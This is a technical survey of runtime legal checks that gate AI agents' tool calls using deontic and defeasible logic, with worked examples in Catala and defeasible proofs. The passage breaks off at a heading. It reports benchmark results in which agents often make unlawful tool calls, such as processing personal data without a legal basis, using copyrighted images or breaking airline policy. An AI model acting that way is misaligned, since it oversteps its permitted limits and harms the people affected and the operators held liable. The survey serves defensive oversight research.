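# Defeasible and deontic logic for checking the actions of AI agents against law at runtime

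## What a legal check of an agent's action has to decide

An AI agent is a language model that can call functions, known as tools, to send an email, query a customer database, pay an invoice or sign a contract. The model chooses which functions to call, with which arguments and in what order. Some of those calls can break the law, and the company that runs the agent will usually be held responsible. One safeguard is a runtime check, in which software outside the agent decides, just before an action takes effect, whether the norms in force allow it. A norm is a rule of the form "if these conditions hold, this is obligatory, forbidden or permitted".

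Statutes consist largely of norms, but they rarely just list allowed and forbidden actions. They contain exceptions, and exceptions to those exceptions, and some rules outrank others. Many duties have deadlines, and some begin only after someone breaks a different duty. Two branches of logic deal with these features. Deontic logic covers obligation, prohibition and permission, while defeasible logic covers rules that hold unless an exception or a stronger conflicting rule applies. Researchers had combined the two to model legal rules long before language models could call tools. A program can now apply rules written in these logics before it lets an agent act.

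### Where the check sits

For example, an insurance company's agent that handles accident claims might propose the call `get_policyholder_data` for customer 448c, with the option `include_location_history` set to true. This call is only a structured request from the model until other software executes it, and the check runs before that happens.

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) divides the check into three steps: extract, evaluate and apply. An extractor intercepts the request and turns it into a statement of who wants to do what to which resource. The insurance example might be written as the predicates collects(agent, d), locationHistory(d) and about(d, 448c), and the company's records might add a fact such as consent(448c, claims). A rule engine then applies the norms to these facts and returns "permit", "prohibit" or,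 where no rule permits the action, "default-deny". A timeout or an internal error also counts as a denial. In the last step, the software either lets the call through or withholds it and sends the agent a message about the violation. It can also attach a duty to a permitted call, such as notifying the security officer after installing software. In the prototype, a decision took under 10 milliseconds.

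Other groups have built variations on this design. FORGE, the monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), keeps a graph of earlier messages, tool calls and results so that its rules can refer to them. It releases a call only if the rules yield "allow" and do not yield "deny". *Agentao* (2026) adds a middle outcome, in which the software asks for confirmation. A lighter version, in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), uses small Python predicates to check the tool's arguments and the state of the database.

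In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from five countries released joint guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). Joshi and colleagues report that it also recommends evaluating policy at every invocation instead of once at startup. There is therefore little dispute about where to put the check. It is harder to determine what its rules must be able to express, since policy languages common in industry, such as Cedar and Rego, are built to decide between allow and deny.

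### Why the check sits outside the model

Putting the law in the agent's instructions and trusting the model to follow it would be simpler than checking each action. The insurance agent above comes from an experiment on roughly this point, *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which gave agents harmless requests that could be carried out lawfully or unlawfully. The experiment used six workplaces, one each for data protection, scientific misconduct, copyright, competition, discrimination and consumer protection. Each workplace had ten requests written by hand and nine generated variants of each, for a total of 600. Each of seven models answered every request ten times.

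One request is for a summary of a dash-cam video with the relevant audio events. The agent can extract the sounds of horns and the collision. It can also switch on voice detection, which the benchmark counts as processing personal data without a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. A run fails if any tool call contains an argument that the scoring key lists as unlawful for that request.

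The share of lawful runs ranged from 38.1% for Qwen3 14B to 55.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The confidence intervals are wide (46.1% to 64.5% for Gemini), and those of the best and worst models overlap slightly, so the ranking means little. The low overall share is harder to attribute to chance. Larger models did not consistently do better. Qwen3 8B, at 52.7%, outperformed the 14B and 32B versions. Lichkovski and colleagues then added the text of the relevant EU articles to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. They tested this only on Gemini 2.5 Flash and describe the difference as negligible.

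These results call for caution, partly because the system prompt in the insurance setting told the agent to use its tools as comprehensively as it could, which is close to telling it to switch every option on. The researchers also discarded runs in which the model never called the necessary tool, which left only about 30% of runs in the worst category. The models are also old by now.

Instructions worked better in later experiments on newer models, but still not well enough. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested eleven models on choosing images for websites, merchandise and pitch decks, always with a public-domain alternative available. Under a neutral prompt, the models chose a copyrighted image in about 38% to 50% of runs. A reminder to respect intellectual property reduced this to about 10% to 25%. People did no better than the best models under the neutral prompt,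 at about 36%, but their rate fell to nearly zero after the reminder. In roughly 45% of the violating runs examined, the agent had never opened the file's metadata, which contained the copyright notice. Software that reads the metadata before every submission avoids this problem.

The Aithos Foundation (2026), in *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, tested agents on provisions of the GDPR and the EU AI Act. Prompts that named the jurisdiction, quoted the statute and gave worked examples of the breach raised average compliance from 31% to 44%, and the best model reached about 70%. In these scenarios the deployer's instructions call for the unlawful act, so the figures measure how models handle contradictory orders and are a poor estimate of how often agents break the law unprompted. But contradictory orders are common enough in companies, and a check outside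 the model does not have to weigh one order against the other.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) compared both arrangements on one benchmark, a simulated airline service desk. With the airline's policy in its prompt, an agent broke the encoded clauses in 66.3% of the calls that changed something, such as a booking (36.8% on a laxer reading of the clause about customer confirmation). With an external gate, the rate was 2.6%. The benchmark used company policy rather than statute, and the gate checked the kind of clause that fits simple rules, but this is still the most direct evidence here for moving the decision out of the model. The gate doesn't improve the agent's reasoning, so a confused or manipulated agent will keep proposing forbidden calls, which then fail.

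The external rules must handle exceptions like those in the scoring key of EU-Agent-Bench. In one request, the customer has consented to the processing of her facial data, so the key no longer lists face detection as an unlawful argument, though it still lists reading license plates. Lichkovski and colleagues worked out such exceptions by hand for each request, but a runtime check has to derive them.

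### What norms are made of

Deontic logic has three basic operators. O stands for obligation, as in "an agent that reads a regulated dataset must log the access", F for prohibition, as in "no agent may delete a user record", and P for permission, as in "any agent may read a public document". Logicians usually treat a prohibition as an obligation to refrain, so F *a* means the same as O ¬*a*, where ¬ is "not".

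Norms differ from other constraints on a system in that agents can break them. A negative number where a program requires a positive one is an error in the program. But if an agent deletes something when the law forbids deletion, the agent has violated the prohibition, which remains in force. A formalism that turns every violation into a contradiction therefore cannot describe the situations in which law matters most.

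Many legal rules define terms. Lawyers call these rules constitutive, and they call rules that direct conduct prescriptive. For example, "A pediatric oncology record is a health record, and a health record is protected health information" is constitutive. "No agent may read protected health information" is prescriptive, and it applies to the oncology record only because of the definition. A check needs both kinds of rule, because without the definitions every prohibition would have to list every type of record it covers.

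Most norms are defeasible, meaning that they can have exceptions. For example, an organisation may forbid the export of regulated datasets but let an agent export one if it presents an approval from the compliance office. Someone who knows only that the dataset is regulated should conclude that the agent may not export it, then withdraw that conclusion on learning of the approval. In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Reasoning in which a new fact can remove an earlier conclusion is called non-monotonic.

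### A small statute as a test case

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, wrote a fictional Privacy Act that packs these features into three sections. He based it on Australia's privacy principles, where clauses with the same logical structure occur. Slightly shortened, it reads:

1. Nobody may collect personal data, unless a court order authorises it.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal data before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
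3. Nobody may collect medical data, unless they are permitted to collect personal data.

The Act defines personal and medical data so that they do not overlap. Let A stand for collecting personal data, B for destroying it unread, C for the court order and D for collecting medical data. Governatori gives the logical form as follows, with → for "if … then" and ∧ for "and":

- F A, and (F A ∧ A) → O B
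- C → P A
- F D
- P A → P D

The duty to destroy applies when a collection breaks the prohibition (F A ∧ A). If it depended on A alone, an investigator with a valid court order would have to destroy the evidence. The formulas must also be read as defeasible, because with a court order the first line yields F A and the second yields P A, and under the Act the permission plainly overrides the prohibition.

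With a court order, P A defeats the ban on personal data and P D follows from P A, so the entity commits no breach, whatever it collects. Without a court order, both prohibitions apply. A dash in the table marks a circumstance that does not affect that row's verdict.

| Court order (C) | Personal data collected (A) | Destroyed unread (B) | Medical data collected (D) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
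| yes | – | – | – | compliant |
| no | no | – | no | compliant |
| no | yes | yes | – | weakly compliant: breach of the ban on A, repaired by B |
| no | yes | no | – | not compliant: unrepaired breach of the ban on A |
| no | – | – | yes | not compliant: breach of the ban on D |

Some situations match two rows. Both verdicts then apply, and a single unrepaired breach makes the whole situation non-compliant.

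This happens in Governatori's test case. An entity without a court order collects personal data and medical data at the same time. It then notices its mistake and destroys the personal data unread. The destruction excuses the collection of the personal data but not of the medical data, because under section 3 the latter depends on whether the entity was *permitted* to collect personal data, and it never was. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all agreed that collecting the medical data was illegal. He calls this only a pseudo-empirical validation.

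A program that keeps only one flag for each action, "fine" or "not fine", can confuse an excuse with a permission. After the destruction, it sets the flag for A to "fine" because no sanction is due. When it then evaluates section 3, it finds A in order and wrongly clears D as well. Governatori constructed the case to show that a natural encoding in temporal logic also classifies the entity as compliant. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016) reply in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* that the fault lies with that particular encoding.

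Alechina and colleagues also observe that the table is imprecise about time. It assigns truth values to all four letters at once, whereas the destruction comes after the collection, and a real statute would limit how long after. When an agent asks to collect personal data without a court order, a runtime check can only refuse, because nobody knows yet whether the agent will destroy the data. The third row becomes relevant once such a collection has already happened, perhaps because another system made it or because the court order turned out to be invalid. From then on, the check has to treat the agent's requests differently, because a call that opens the file would forfeit the defence even though no section of the Act forbids opening files.

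### Facts and vague terms

The logic takes as given whether A, B, C and D are true. If the extractor labels a medical record as personal data, the rule engine will apply the wrong section without raising an error. Designers of runtime checks therefore restrict where facts may come from. The gate of Yu and colleagues accepts facts from tool results and the user's turns, but never from the model's own claims. *ActGov* (2026) lets a language model extract certain features of a call, such as the origin of a parameter, and leaves the decision to fixed predicates.

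Vague terms are a deeper difficulty. Article 5 of the GDPR requires "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data, and no rule engine can compute what is reasonable. Legal theorists call this the open texture of law, meaning that a term has clear cases and borderline cases that someone has to judge. That judgment must be made before the check runs. A compliance officer might decide, for example, that a correction within three days of a complaint is reasonable, and the three-day limit is then written into the rule. The rule is therefore an interpretation of the law, and its authority is that of the person who made the interpretation. According to *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), earlier formalisations of privacy law often rested on ad hoc interpretations tailored to one field of application.

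If a policy depends on a term that nobody can settle in advance, a monitor cannot check it, whichever logic encodes the policy. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) sorts policies by whether a monitor can decide them from the current call alone, also needs earlier events, or needs the elapsed time as well. Structural monitoring cannot handle policies that depend on the meaning of free text. The benchmarks had to work around the same limit. Hui and colleagues chose commercial settings in which a fair-use defence is implausible, and Lichkovski and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring leaves aside GDPR justifications such as legitimate interest.

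### Requirements for the logic

Once the facts and the terms are fixed, a logic for runtime checks has eight things to get right.

- Exceptions: a court order must lift the ban on collecting personal data, and the ban must return when the order is missing, without anyone rewriting it.
- Priorities: an organisation may forbid all exports of data while a project rule allows one and a subpoena demands another. The rules need a stated order of precedence, which should not depend on their position in a file.
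- Breach and repair: the check has to represent a violation without collapsing into contradiction, derive the duty that follows from it, and distinguish a repaired breach from clean conduct.
- Permissions: section 3 of the Privacy Act turns on whether a permission exists, so the absence of a sanction cannot stand in for one. The check also needs a policy for actions that no rule mentions.
- Conflicts: one duty may require an agent to keep a record that another requires it to delete, with nothing to rank them.
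- Jurisdiction: the GDPR can apply to a Japanese or American company that handles the data of people in the EU, so the check must first work out whose norms are in force.
- Time: obligations start, lapse and fall due, and some hold at every moment while others need fulfilling only once.
- Speed: the agent waits for the verdict. Joshi and colleagues needed milliseconds and Yu and colleagues microseconds, but with rules much simpler than a full statute.

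## Exceptions: default logic and its implementation in Catala

In the fictional Privacy Act, a court order lifts the ban on collecting personal data. In classical logic the ban would read "if there is no court order, nobody may collect personal data", and a program would have to establish that no order exists before applying the ban. Lawyers usually start from the general rule instead and give it up if an exception turns out to apply. Default logic formalises this reasoning, and Catala, a programming language for statutes, implements a restricted version of default logic.

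### Default rules and their ranking

The basic rule comes from Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*. A default has the form

a : b / c

and means that if a holds, and b is consistent with what is known, one may conclude c. Antoniou, in *A Tutorial on Default Logics*, illustrates it with a simplified rule of German law, under which the state usually expels foreigners who have committed a crime, but not political refugees:

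- criminal ∧ foreigner : expel / expel
- politicalRefugee → ¬expel

The second line is an ordinary classical rule. If we know only that someone is a foreigner and has committed a crime, nothing contradicts expulsion, so the default applies without proof that the person is not a refugee. If we then learn that the person is a refugee, the second line yields ¬expel. Expulsion is no longer consistent with what we know, so the default stops applying and we withdraw the conclusion.

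A runtime check also works from incomplete records, so the risk depends on whether a missing fact would have permitted or prohibited the action. If a court order would lift the ban but none is on file, the default keeps the ban in place, and the worst outcome is a needless refusal. But another rule might let an agent use a customer's data if she has consented, unless she has withdrawn her consent. If her withdrawal is in an inbox that the extractor doesn't read, the default allows an unlawful use.

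Defaults can also block each other. In another of Antoniou's examples, Greens typically dislike cars and members of an automobile club typically like them. For someone who is both, whichever default applies first blocks the other. Reiter's logic then has two acceptable sets of conclusions, known as extensions, and no way of choosing between them. Some collections of defaults have no extension. Both outcomes are awkward for a runtime check, which has to return one verdict.

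Ranking the defaults determines which one applies when they conflict. *Prioritizing Default Logic* (Brewka and Eiter, 2000) showed that earlier ways of ranking them violated two natural principles for handling preferences, and developed a version that satisfies both. In the simplest case, a program starts with the known facts and goes through the defaults from strongest to weakest, adding each one that doesn't contradict the facts or the defaults already added.

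### Lawsky's argument about statutes

The legal scholar Sarah Lawsky argued that tax law has this form. Many accounts of legal reasoning treat the application of a statute as plain deduction once the meaning of the words is settled. Lawsky (2017), in *A Logic for Statutes*, disagrees, and uses the deduction for interest payments in Section 163 of the US tax code as her main example. Inari, in *Default logic*, condenses it to three rules:

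- R1: a taxpayer may deduct interest.
- R2: a taxpayer may not deduct personal interest.
- R3: a taxpayer may deduct personal interest on a loan of up to $1 million for buying a home.

If these rules are read as classical statements, they contradict each other, because interest on a home loan would be both deductible and not deductible. The ranking R3 > R2 > R1 gives every payment one answer. Home-loan interest is deductible, interest on a loan for a holiday is not, and interest that isn't personal falls under R1.

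The three rules do not contain the ranking. Pertierra, Lawsky and colleagues, in *Towards Formalizing Statute Law as Default Logic through Automatic Semantic Parsing*, call for a metarule to supply it, and here "the more specific rule wins" is enough. Lawsky counts this as an advantage, because lawyers make such priority decisions all the time without stating them, and default logic requires whoever formalises the statute to write them down. The formal version also keeps the layout of the text, with the general rule first and the exceptions after it, which makes drafting errors easier to find.

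According to Inari, Lawsky grants that one can translate default logic into classical logic. Her argument is therefore about which notation fits statutes best, and does not show that other notations cannot express them.

### Catala's default term

Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, turned Lawsky's analysis into a working programming language. They designed it for tax, family benefits, pensions and similar areas, where the law describes a calculation and leaves little to judgment. Each paragraph of the statute stands in the source file, followed by the code for that paragraph. At the core of the language is the default term:

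⟨e₁, …, eₙ | condition :- consequence⟩

The e's are the exceptions. They can be default terms themselves, so exceptions can have exceptions. Catala evaluates them first, and each one produces either a value or "empty" (written ∅), which means that it does not apply. Four rules then determine the result:

| Exceptions that produce a value | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| exactly one | not evaluated | the value of that exception |
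| two or more | not evaluated | conflict error (⊛) |
| none | true | the consequence |
| none | false | empty (∅) |

The two errors behave differently. If an exception is empty, the default term around it simply moves on. A conflict stops the whole program.

Catala keeps the structure of Reiter's defaults but little of their reasoning from missing information. It evaluates conditions on the supplied inputs instead of checking whether an assumption is consistent with what is known. If the program needs an input that nobody supplied, execution aborts. However, yes-or-no conditions defined by rules count as false until a rule makes them true.

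### Section 121, step by step

Merigoux and colleagues use Section 121 of the US tax code as their running example. It lets people who sell their main home exclude part of the gain from taxable income if they owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the five years before the sale. The exclusion is generally capped at $250,000.

For a married couple filing a joint return, the cap is $500,000 if at least one spouse meets the ownership requirement, both meet the residence requirement, and neither has used the exclusion for another sale in the previous two years. The $500,000 cap also applies to an unmarried surviving spouse if the sale takes place within two years of the death and the couple met those requirements just before the death.

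Let J stand for the conditions on joint returns and S for those on surviving spouses. In simplified form, the cap is

⟨ ⟨ | J :- $500,000⟩, ⟨ | S :- $500,000⟩ | true :- $250,000 ⟩

For a single seller, J and S are both false, so both exceptions are empty by the fourth rule. The outer condition is always true, so the third rule gives $250,000, and the seller pays tax on $150,000 of a $400,000 gain. For a couple who meet the conditions, the first exception produces $500,000 and the second is empty, so the first rule returns $500,000 and none of the same gain is taxable.

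Other parts of the section need more than one default term. If a couple filing jointly fails the conditions, their cap is the sum of the caps each spouse would have if unmarried. Catala handles this with scopes, which are modules that work like functions. The program can run the scope for a single person once for each spouse and add the results. The encoding covers about 15% of the section, up to paragraph (b)(4), and took four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers.

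Following the statute's structure can expose exceptions that other programmers missed. When Merigoux and colleagues encoded French family benefits, they compared their code with the official simulator's. The simulator applied an income cap to single-child families in overseas territories, where the law does not apply it. Its maintainers corrected the error.

It is less clear whether lawyers can check such code. Merigoux and colleagues showed 18 law students without programming experience part of the Section 121 program, with an error planted by reversing a comparison. After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, but only two of them spotted the error. Merigoux and colleagues find this very encouraging after a two-hour introduction, but the other five students were willing to certify a faulty program.

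### When two exceptions apply at once

J and S might both be true, for example if a widow sells the house a few months after her husband's death and still files a joint return for that year. Both exceptions give $500,000, so a tax official would see no difficulty, but Catala reports a conflict because its second rule counts the exceptions that produce a value without comparing those values.

*CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) states that two exceptions conflict even if they lead to the same result. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) still gives the same rule, but it restates the 2021 design and does not test a compiler. Anyone who relies on this behaviour should test two such exceptions on their own version of the compiler.

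The rule is inconvenient for permissions. In the 2021 design, Catala rewrites every separate rule for a yes-or-no condition as an exception to "false". Suppose one rule lets an agent export data with the customer's consent and another lets it do so under a court order. If the agent has both, the two rules conflict, and a gate that treats the resulting error as a denial will refuse an export that the law allows on both grounds. The programmer can join the two grounds with "or" in a single rule, though the code then departs from the statute's layout, or make one rule an exception to the other.

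The strictness has some merit. If Congress later changed one of the two $500,000 amounts, the overlap between J and S would become a real contradiction, and the program would already have flagged the overlap.

Section 121 also contains a real contradiction, which *Limiting Inconsistencies in Legal Languages* (Lawsky, 2026) examines. Subsection (c) reduces the cap proportionally for people who sell too early for specified reasons. For couples whose cap is the sum of two individual caps, the text leaves open whether to reduce each individual cap separately or to reduce the joint $500,000. Suppose one spouse has lived in the house for two years and the other for one. Separate reduction gives $250,000 plus $125,000, or $375,000. Reducing the joint amount gives $250,000 if the shorter stay sets the proportion.

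Marks (2026), in *SSRN Review & Roundup*, explains that the usual ways of settling such questions fail here. Congress enacted the section all at once, so neither provision is later; nor is either more specific. The Treasury and the tax authority have chosen separate reduction in their publications and worksheets, so a programmer can follow that choice.

Lawsky is more concerned with cases in which no authority has chosen a reading of the law. A programmer who has to produce working code will then pick one, although that decision belongs to Congress, the courts or the agencies. Lawsky shows how the programmer can instead use Catala to flag the inconsistency and spell out the alternatives. A runtime check that finds such a conflict should stop and ask a person, since running it again on the same facts will give the same error.

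### Searching for conflicts before deployment

It is better to find these conflicts before an agent is waiting for a verdict. Goutagny and colleagues built CUTECat, which searches Catala programs for these conflicts by concolic execution, a method that combines concrete test runs with symbolic reasoning about the conditions each run met.

The example is an invented income tax. The rate is 20%, but households earning no more than $10,000 pay 10%, and households with three or more children pay 15%. Neither exception has priority over the other. The tool might start with a household that earns $50,000 and has one child. It computes a rate of 20% and records that both conditions were false. It then reverses one or more of the recorded conditions and uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints, to find a household that fits. Eventually it tries a household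 with an income of $8,000 and three children. Both exceptions apply, so the run ends in a conflict error, and the tool can show a lawyer the specific household that caused it.

The search continues until the tool has tried every feasible path through the program or runs out of time. Catala programs have no loops or recursion, which removes a well-known obstacle to this kind of testing. The largest Catala program available at the time covers the French housing benefits and has 19,655 lines, including the specification. CUTECat generated 186,390 tests for it in less than seven hours of processor time. CUTECat also finds divisions by zero and situations for which the program has no answer.

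The program itself reports all of these failures. If a programmer has misread the law and the program returns a definite but wrong amount, someone still has to compare the result with the statute, and nobody will do that for 186,390 cases.

### What Catala leaves out of default logic

In Brewka and Eiter's logic, the ranking of rules is part of the data, and the reasoner compares the rules while it runs. Merigoux and colleagues first built Catala that way. They found that version nearly impossible to explain and very hard to prove correct, and they never needed it for the statutes they studied. In the published language, each variable has its own tree of exceptions, and the programmer fixes the priorities when writing the code.

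A Catala program therefore cannot work out a ranking from the facts of the case. For example, a company might tell its agent that whichever of two contract documents was signed later prevails. If the signing dates are inputs, the programmer has to write ordinary conditions to cover both cases, whichever document came first.

Catala also detects conflicts only within a single variable. If one part of a program sets `must_keep_record` to true and another sets `must_delete_record` to true, Catala reports no error. For Catala to detect the clash, the programmer has to foresee it and define one variable, such as `what_to_do_with_record`, with "keep" and "delete" as competing values.

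Catala also lacks general recursion. The compiler sorts the definitions so that each one comes after those it depends on, and it rejects circular definitions. Merigoux and colleagues never found a circular reference in a statute. Private documents do contain them, as when two insurance policies each promise to pay only if the other does not. Reiter's logic can represent that pair and gives two extensions, but the Catala compiler rejects it.

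In return, every evaluation terminates, which matters when an agent is waiting, and Catala needs much less computation than general default logic. The Catala program for French family benefits took about 150 milliseconds per household in the interpreter and half a millisecond once compiled. The simpler design also let Merigoux and colleagues use the F* proof assistant to prove that the compiler's most delicate translation step preserves the meaning of default terms. The proof omits some language features, and the production compiler is separate code that they compared with the proof by reading the two side by side.

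### Whether if/else would do

If default logic translates into classical logic, a programmer may wonder why a new language is necessary. Inari rewrites Lawsky's three interest rules as an ordinary case expression that tests first for a home loan, then for personal interest, and then covers everything else. The order of the cases replaces the ranking of the rules, and the answers are the same. Catala's compiler also turns every default term into ordinary code, which supports the objection.

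The two approaches behave differently when the law has not ranked its exceptions. In the invented income tax, an if/else chain has to test either income or children first. A poor family with three children then pays 10% or 15% depending on which test the programmer happened to write first, and nobody notices the choice. For the same family, Catala stops and reports that the two exceptions conflict.

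According to Inari's notes, a colleague compared default logic to a decision table where the first matching row takes precedence, and classical logic to one where only one row may match. Catala combines the two approaches. In a chain of exceptions to exceptions, the innermost one that applies takes precedence, but among exceptions at the same level, only one may apply.

Labelled exceptions also make the code easier to amend when the law changes. The rules on French family benefits are spread over 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. With labelled exceptions, a programmer can add the code for a new article next to its text, wherever that is in the file, instead of having to find the right place among the existing cases of an if/else chain. Grimmelmann (2022) notes in *Programming Languages and Law* that languages without defeasibility can need "cumbersome circumlocutions"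 for statutory exceptions.

L4, another language for legal rules, gets much of this benefit with a simpler mechanism. Legalese's *Default Reasoning and Exceptions* explains that "A UNLESS B" in L4 means exactly "A and not B". UNLESS binds more loosely than "and" and "or", so the exception applies to the whole rule before it, as it would in an English sentence. Legalese recommends giving each provision its own named rule, so that an amendment changes only the rule for that provision. It also says that UNLESS is classical logic, and that L4 neither infers priorities nor retracts conclusions when someone adds a rule.

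For yes-or-no questions, UNLESS is sometimes the safer choice. Legalese gives the example that a licence holder may drive, unless the licence is suspended, unless a court has stayed the suspension. In L4 this becomes "licence and not (suspended and not stayed)". A direct transcription into Catala's default terms would be

⟨ ⟨ ⟨ | stayed :- true⟩ | suspended :- false⟩ | licence :- true ⟩

A person's licence may expire after a court has stayed its suspension. Under the L4 rule, this person may not drive. In the Catala version, the innermost exception evaluates to "true". Catala uses the value of a single valid exception without checking the surrounding conditions, so the whole expression evaluates to "true" and the program lets the person drive without a licence. The programmer can prevent this by computing in a separate variable whether the suspension is in effect, but the language does not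 require it.

UNLESS or a careful if/else chain is probably enough for a gate with a few dozen yes-or-no rules in a settled order of priority. Catala is worth the effort when many provisions affect the same value and the drafters may not have ranked them all.

### The Privacy Act in Catala

The core of the Privacy Act takes two default terms:

- `may_collect_personal` = ⟨ ⟨ | court_order :- true⟩ | true :- false ⟩
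- `may_collect_medical` = ⟨ ⟨ | may_collect_personal :- true⟩ | true :- false ⟩

With a court order, the exception in the first line produces "true", which makes the exception in the second line apply too. Without one, both exceptions are empty and both variables are false. If the order turns out to be missing, the ban applies again the next time the program runs, and nobody has to edit a rule.

This encoding also gets Governatori's test case right. Neither definition includes the destruction of the personal data, so without a court order `may_collect_personal` stays false and collecting medical data stays forbidden.

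A runtime check must also determine what follows from the breach. The programmer can add a variable `breach`, which is true if the entity has collected personal data without permission, and set `must_destroy` to true whenever `breach` is true. A third variable, `repaired`, can record that the data was destroyed before anyone opened it. With these variables, the program can reproduce all the verdicts in the table for the Act.

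In Catala, however, `must_destroy` is an ordinary truth value. The language has types for money, dates, durations and conditions, but none for obligations or permissions. It does not connect `must_destroy` with the act of destroying, or distinguish a duty that is in force but unmet from a false statement. If a programmer treats the excuse as a permission and adds the destruction as a second exception to `may_collect_personal`, the program compiles and wrongly permits collection of the medical data. Catala computes the exceptions correctly, but the programmer has to model the obligations and permissions correctly without support from the language.

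### λ_law, a proposal to add obligations

Heydari and Leowald propose to fill this gap with λ_law, an extension of Catala that adds three types, O(τ), P(τ) and F(τ), for obligations, permissions and prohibitions. With suitable typing rules, a compiler could reject a program that uses the absence of a sanction where the law requires a permission. Heydari and Leowald instead intend λ_law for comparing legal systems, for example when one sanctions regime prohibits a transaction that another permits.

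λ_law also lets derived obligations serve as inputs to further rules, an operation called reusable output. If a fact a triggers an obligation x, and x together with a triggers an obligation y, then y is obligatory too. A third addition is arithmetic on dates with explicit rounding, for questions such as when a period of one month from 31 January ends.

Heydari and Leowald describe the article as a theoretical foundation, report no implementation, and state that they have not benchmarked the architecture. In their design, a language model translates statutes into λ_law, and a small program independent of the model checks the result for type errors, gaps and conflicts. They work through three examples on paper: German procedural deadlines, the power of the US Congress to regulate interstate commerce, and the proportionality of sanctions. Only the underlying Catala language exists as software,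 and it contains none of the deontic types.

Heydari and Leowald's design also lacks the rule most needed for the Privacy Act, one for deriving a duty from a violation. Reusable output suits chains in which one duty leads to another, such as a duty to notify a customer that leads to a duty to keep proof of the notification. But the duty to destroy data arises because someone has violated a prohibition that is still in force. Heydari and Leowald also do not say what happens to an obligation after a breach.

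## Priorities between norms: defeasible logic

In Catala, the programmer fixes the priority of every exception when writing the code. Defeasible logic keeps priorities in a separate list, so a lawyer can reverse the ranking of two rules without rewriting either. Donald Nute developed the first defeasible logics, and later researchers produced many variants. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) uses a variant with obligations and permissions to represent the laws for a robot. The version without these additions is enough to show how rules defeat each other.

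### The parts of a defeasible theory

In *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*, Antoniou, Billington and colleagues define a defeasible theory as a triple (F, R, >), where F is a set of facts, R is a set of rules and > is the superiority relation. There are three kinds of rules, each written with its own arrow.

- Facts are statements that nobody disputes, such as "ticket 17 is a complaint".
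- Strict rules (→) hold without exception. They suit definitions, such as oncologyRecord → healthRecord.
- Defeasible rules (⇒) hold unless something defeats them, as in complaint ⇒ ¬mayClose.
- Defeaters (⇝) can block a conclusion but never establish one. Under fraudAlert ⇝ ¬mayPay, an unconfirmed fraud alert does not make a payment unlawful. It only stops the program from concluding that the payment is lawful.
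- The superiority relation lists pairs such as r₂ > r₁, meaning that r₂ wins if both rules apply.

Priorities are local, meaning that a priority between two rules has an effect only if one rule concludes the opposite of the other. The list of priorities should also contain no cycles, since r₁ > r₂ and r₂ > r₁ contradict each other.

Antoniou and colleagues treat a strict rule like a defeasible one if its premise is itself open to dispute, so a stronger rule can defeat it. According to *Superiority*, a documentation page for the reasoning engine Spindle, strict rules always win. The premise in its example is a fact, and in that case the two accounts agree. It is therefore worth testing how Spindle handles a strict rule with a disputed premise.

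### When a conclusion holds

The logic has two grades of proof. +Δq means that q follows from facts and strict rules alone, and +∂q means that q holds defeasibly. A minus sign means that the logic has gone through every way of proving q and found that each one fails. Write R[q] for the rules that conclude q, R_sd[q] for the same rules without the defeaters, and A(r) for the premises of rule r. Then +∂q holds if +Δq does, or if all of these conditions are met:

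- ∃r ∈ R_sd[q] ∀a ∈ A(r): +∂a. Some rule supports q, and all its premises hold.
- −Δ¬q. Facts and strict rules alone do not prove the opposite.
- ∀s ∈ R[¬q]: either ∃a ∈ A(s): −∂a, or ∃t ∈ R_sd[q] with t > s and ∀a ∈ A(t): +∂a. Every rule against q either has a premise that fails or loses to a stronger rule for q that applies.

*From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure as a kind of argument. One side puts forward a rule, then must answer each counterargument by showing that it doesn't apply or that a stronger rule defeats it.

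Their material also offers a good test case. Under the Australian Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code, a provider may not close a customer's complaint, but it may do so if the customer consents. Suppose a further rule, invented here, bars the provider from relying on that consent if it misled the customer. Leaving out the deontic operators, the rules are

- r₁: complaint ⇒ ¬mayClose
- r₂: complaint, consent ⇒ mayClose
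- r₃: complaint, misled ⇒ ¬mayClose

with r₂ > r₁ and r₃ > r₂. An agent asks to close a ticket. The records show a complaint and the customer's consent, and nothing suggests that anyone misled her.

1. complaint and consent are facts, so both hold.
2. No fact or rule yields misled, so −∂misled.
3. r₂ supports mayClose, and its premises hold.
4. No strict rule yields ¬mayClose, so −Δ¬mayClose.
5. Two rules argue against closing. r₁ applies but loses to r₂, and r₃ has a premise that fails (step 2).
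6. Therefore +∂mayClose, and the gate lets the call through.

A call transcript then shows that the provider did mislead the customer. This makes misled a fact, so r₃ applies. No rule overrides r₃, so the proof of mayClose fails. The proof of ¬mayClose succeeds because r₃ supports it and overrides r₂, the only rule against it. The verdict changes without any edit to the rules because, as with Reiter's defaults, the first verdict depended on a missing record.

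The Code also lets a provider close a complaint after complying with certain other clauses. If the provider has complied with one of them and also has consent, two rules support mayClose, and they do not conflict in defeasible logic. Catala would stop with an error if the programmer had written the two grounds as separate exceptions.

For some theories, the logic gives no answer. From the single rule p ⇒ p, it can prove neither +∂p nor −∂p, because it doesn't detect the loop. In *A Flexible Framework for Defeasible Logics*, Antoniou, Billington and colleagues point out that a different treatment of failure does yield −∂p. A gate that allows an action only on a proof of "may" avoids the problem, since it refuses whether the logic proves that "may" is unprovable or gives no answer.

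### Team defeat

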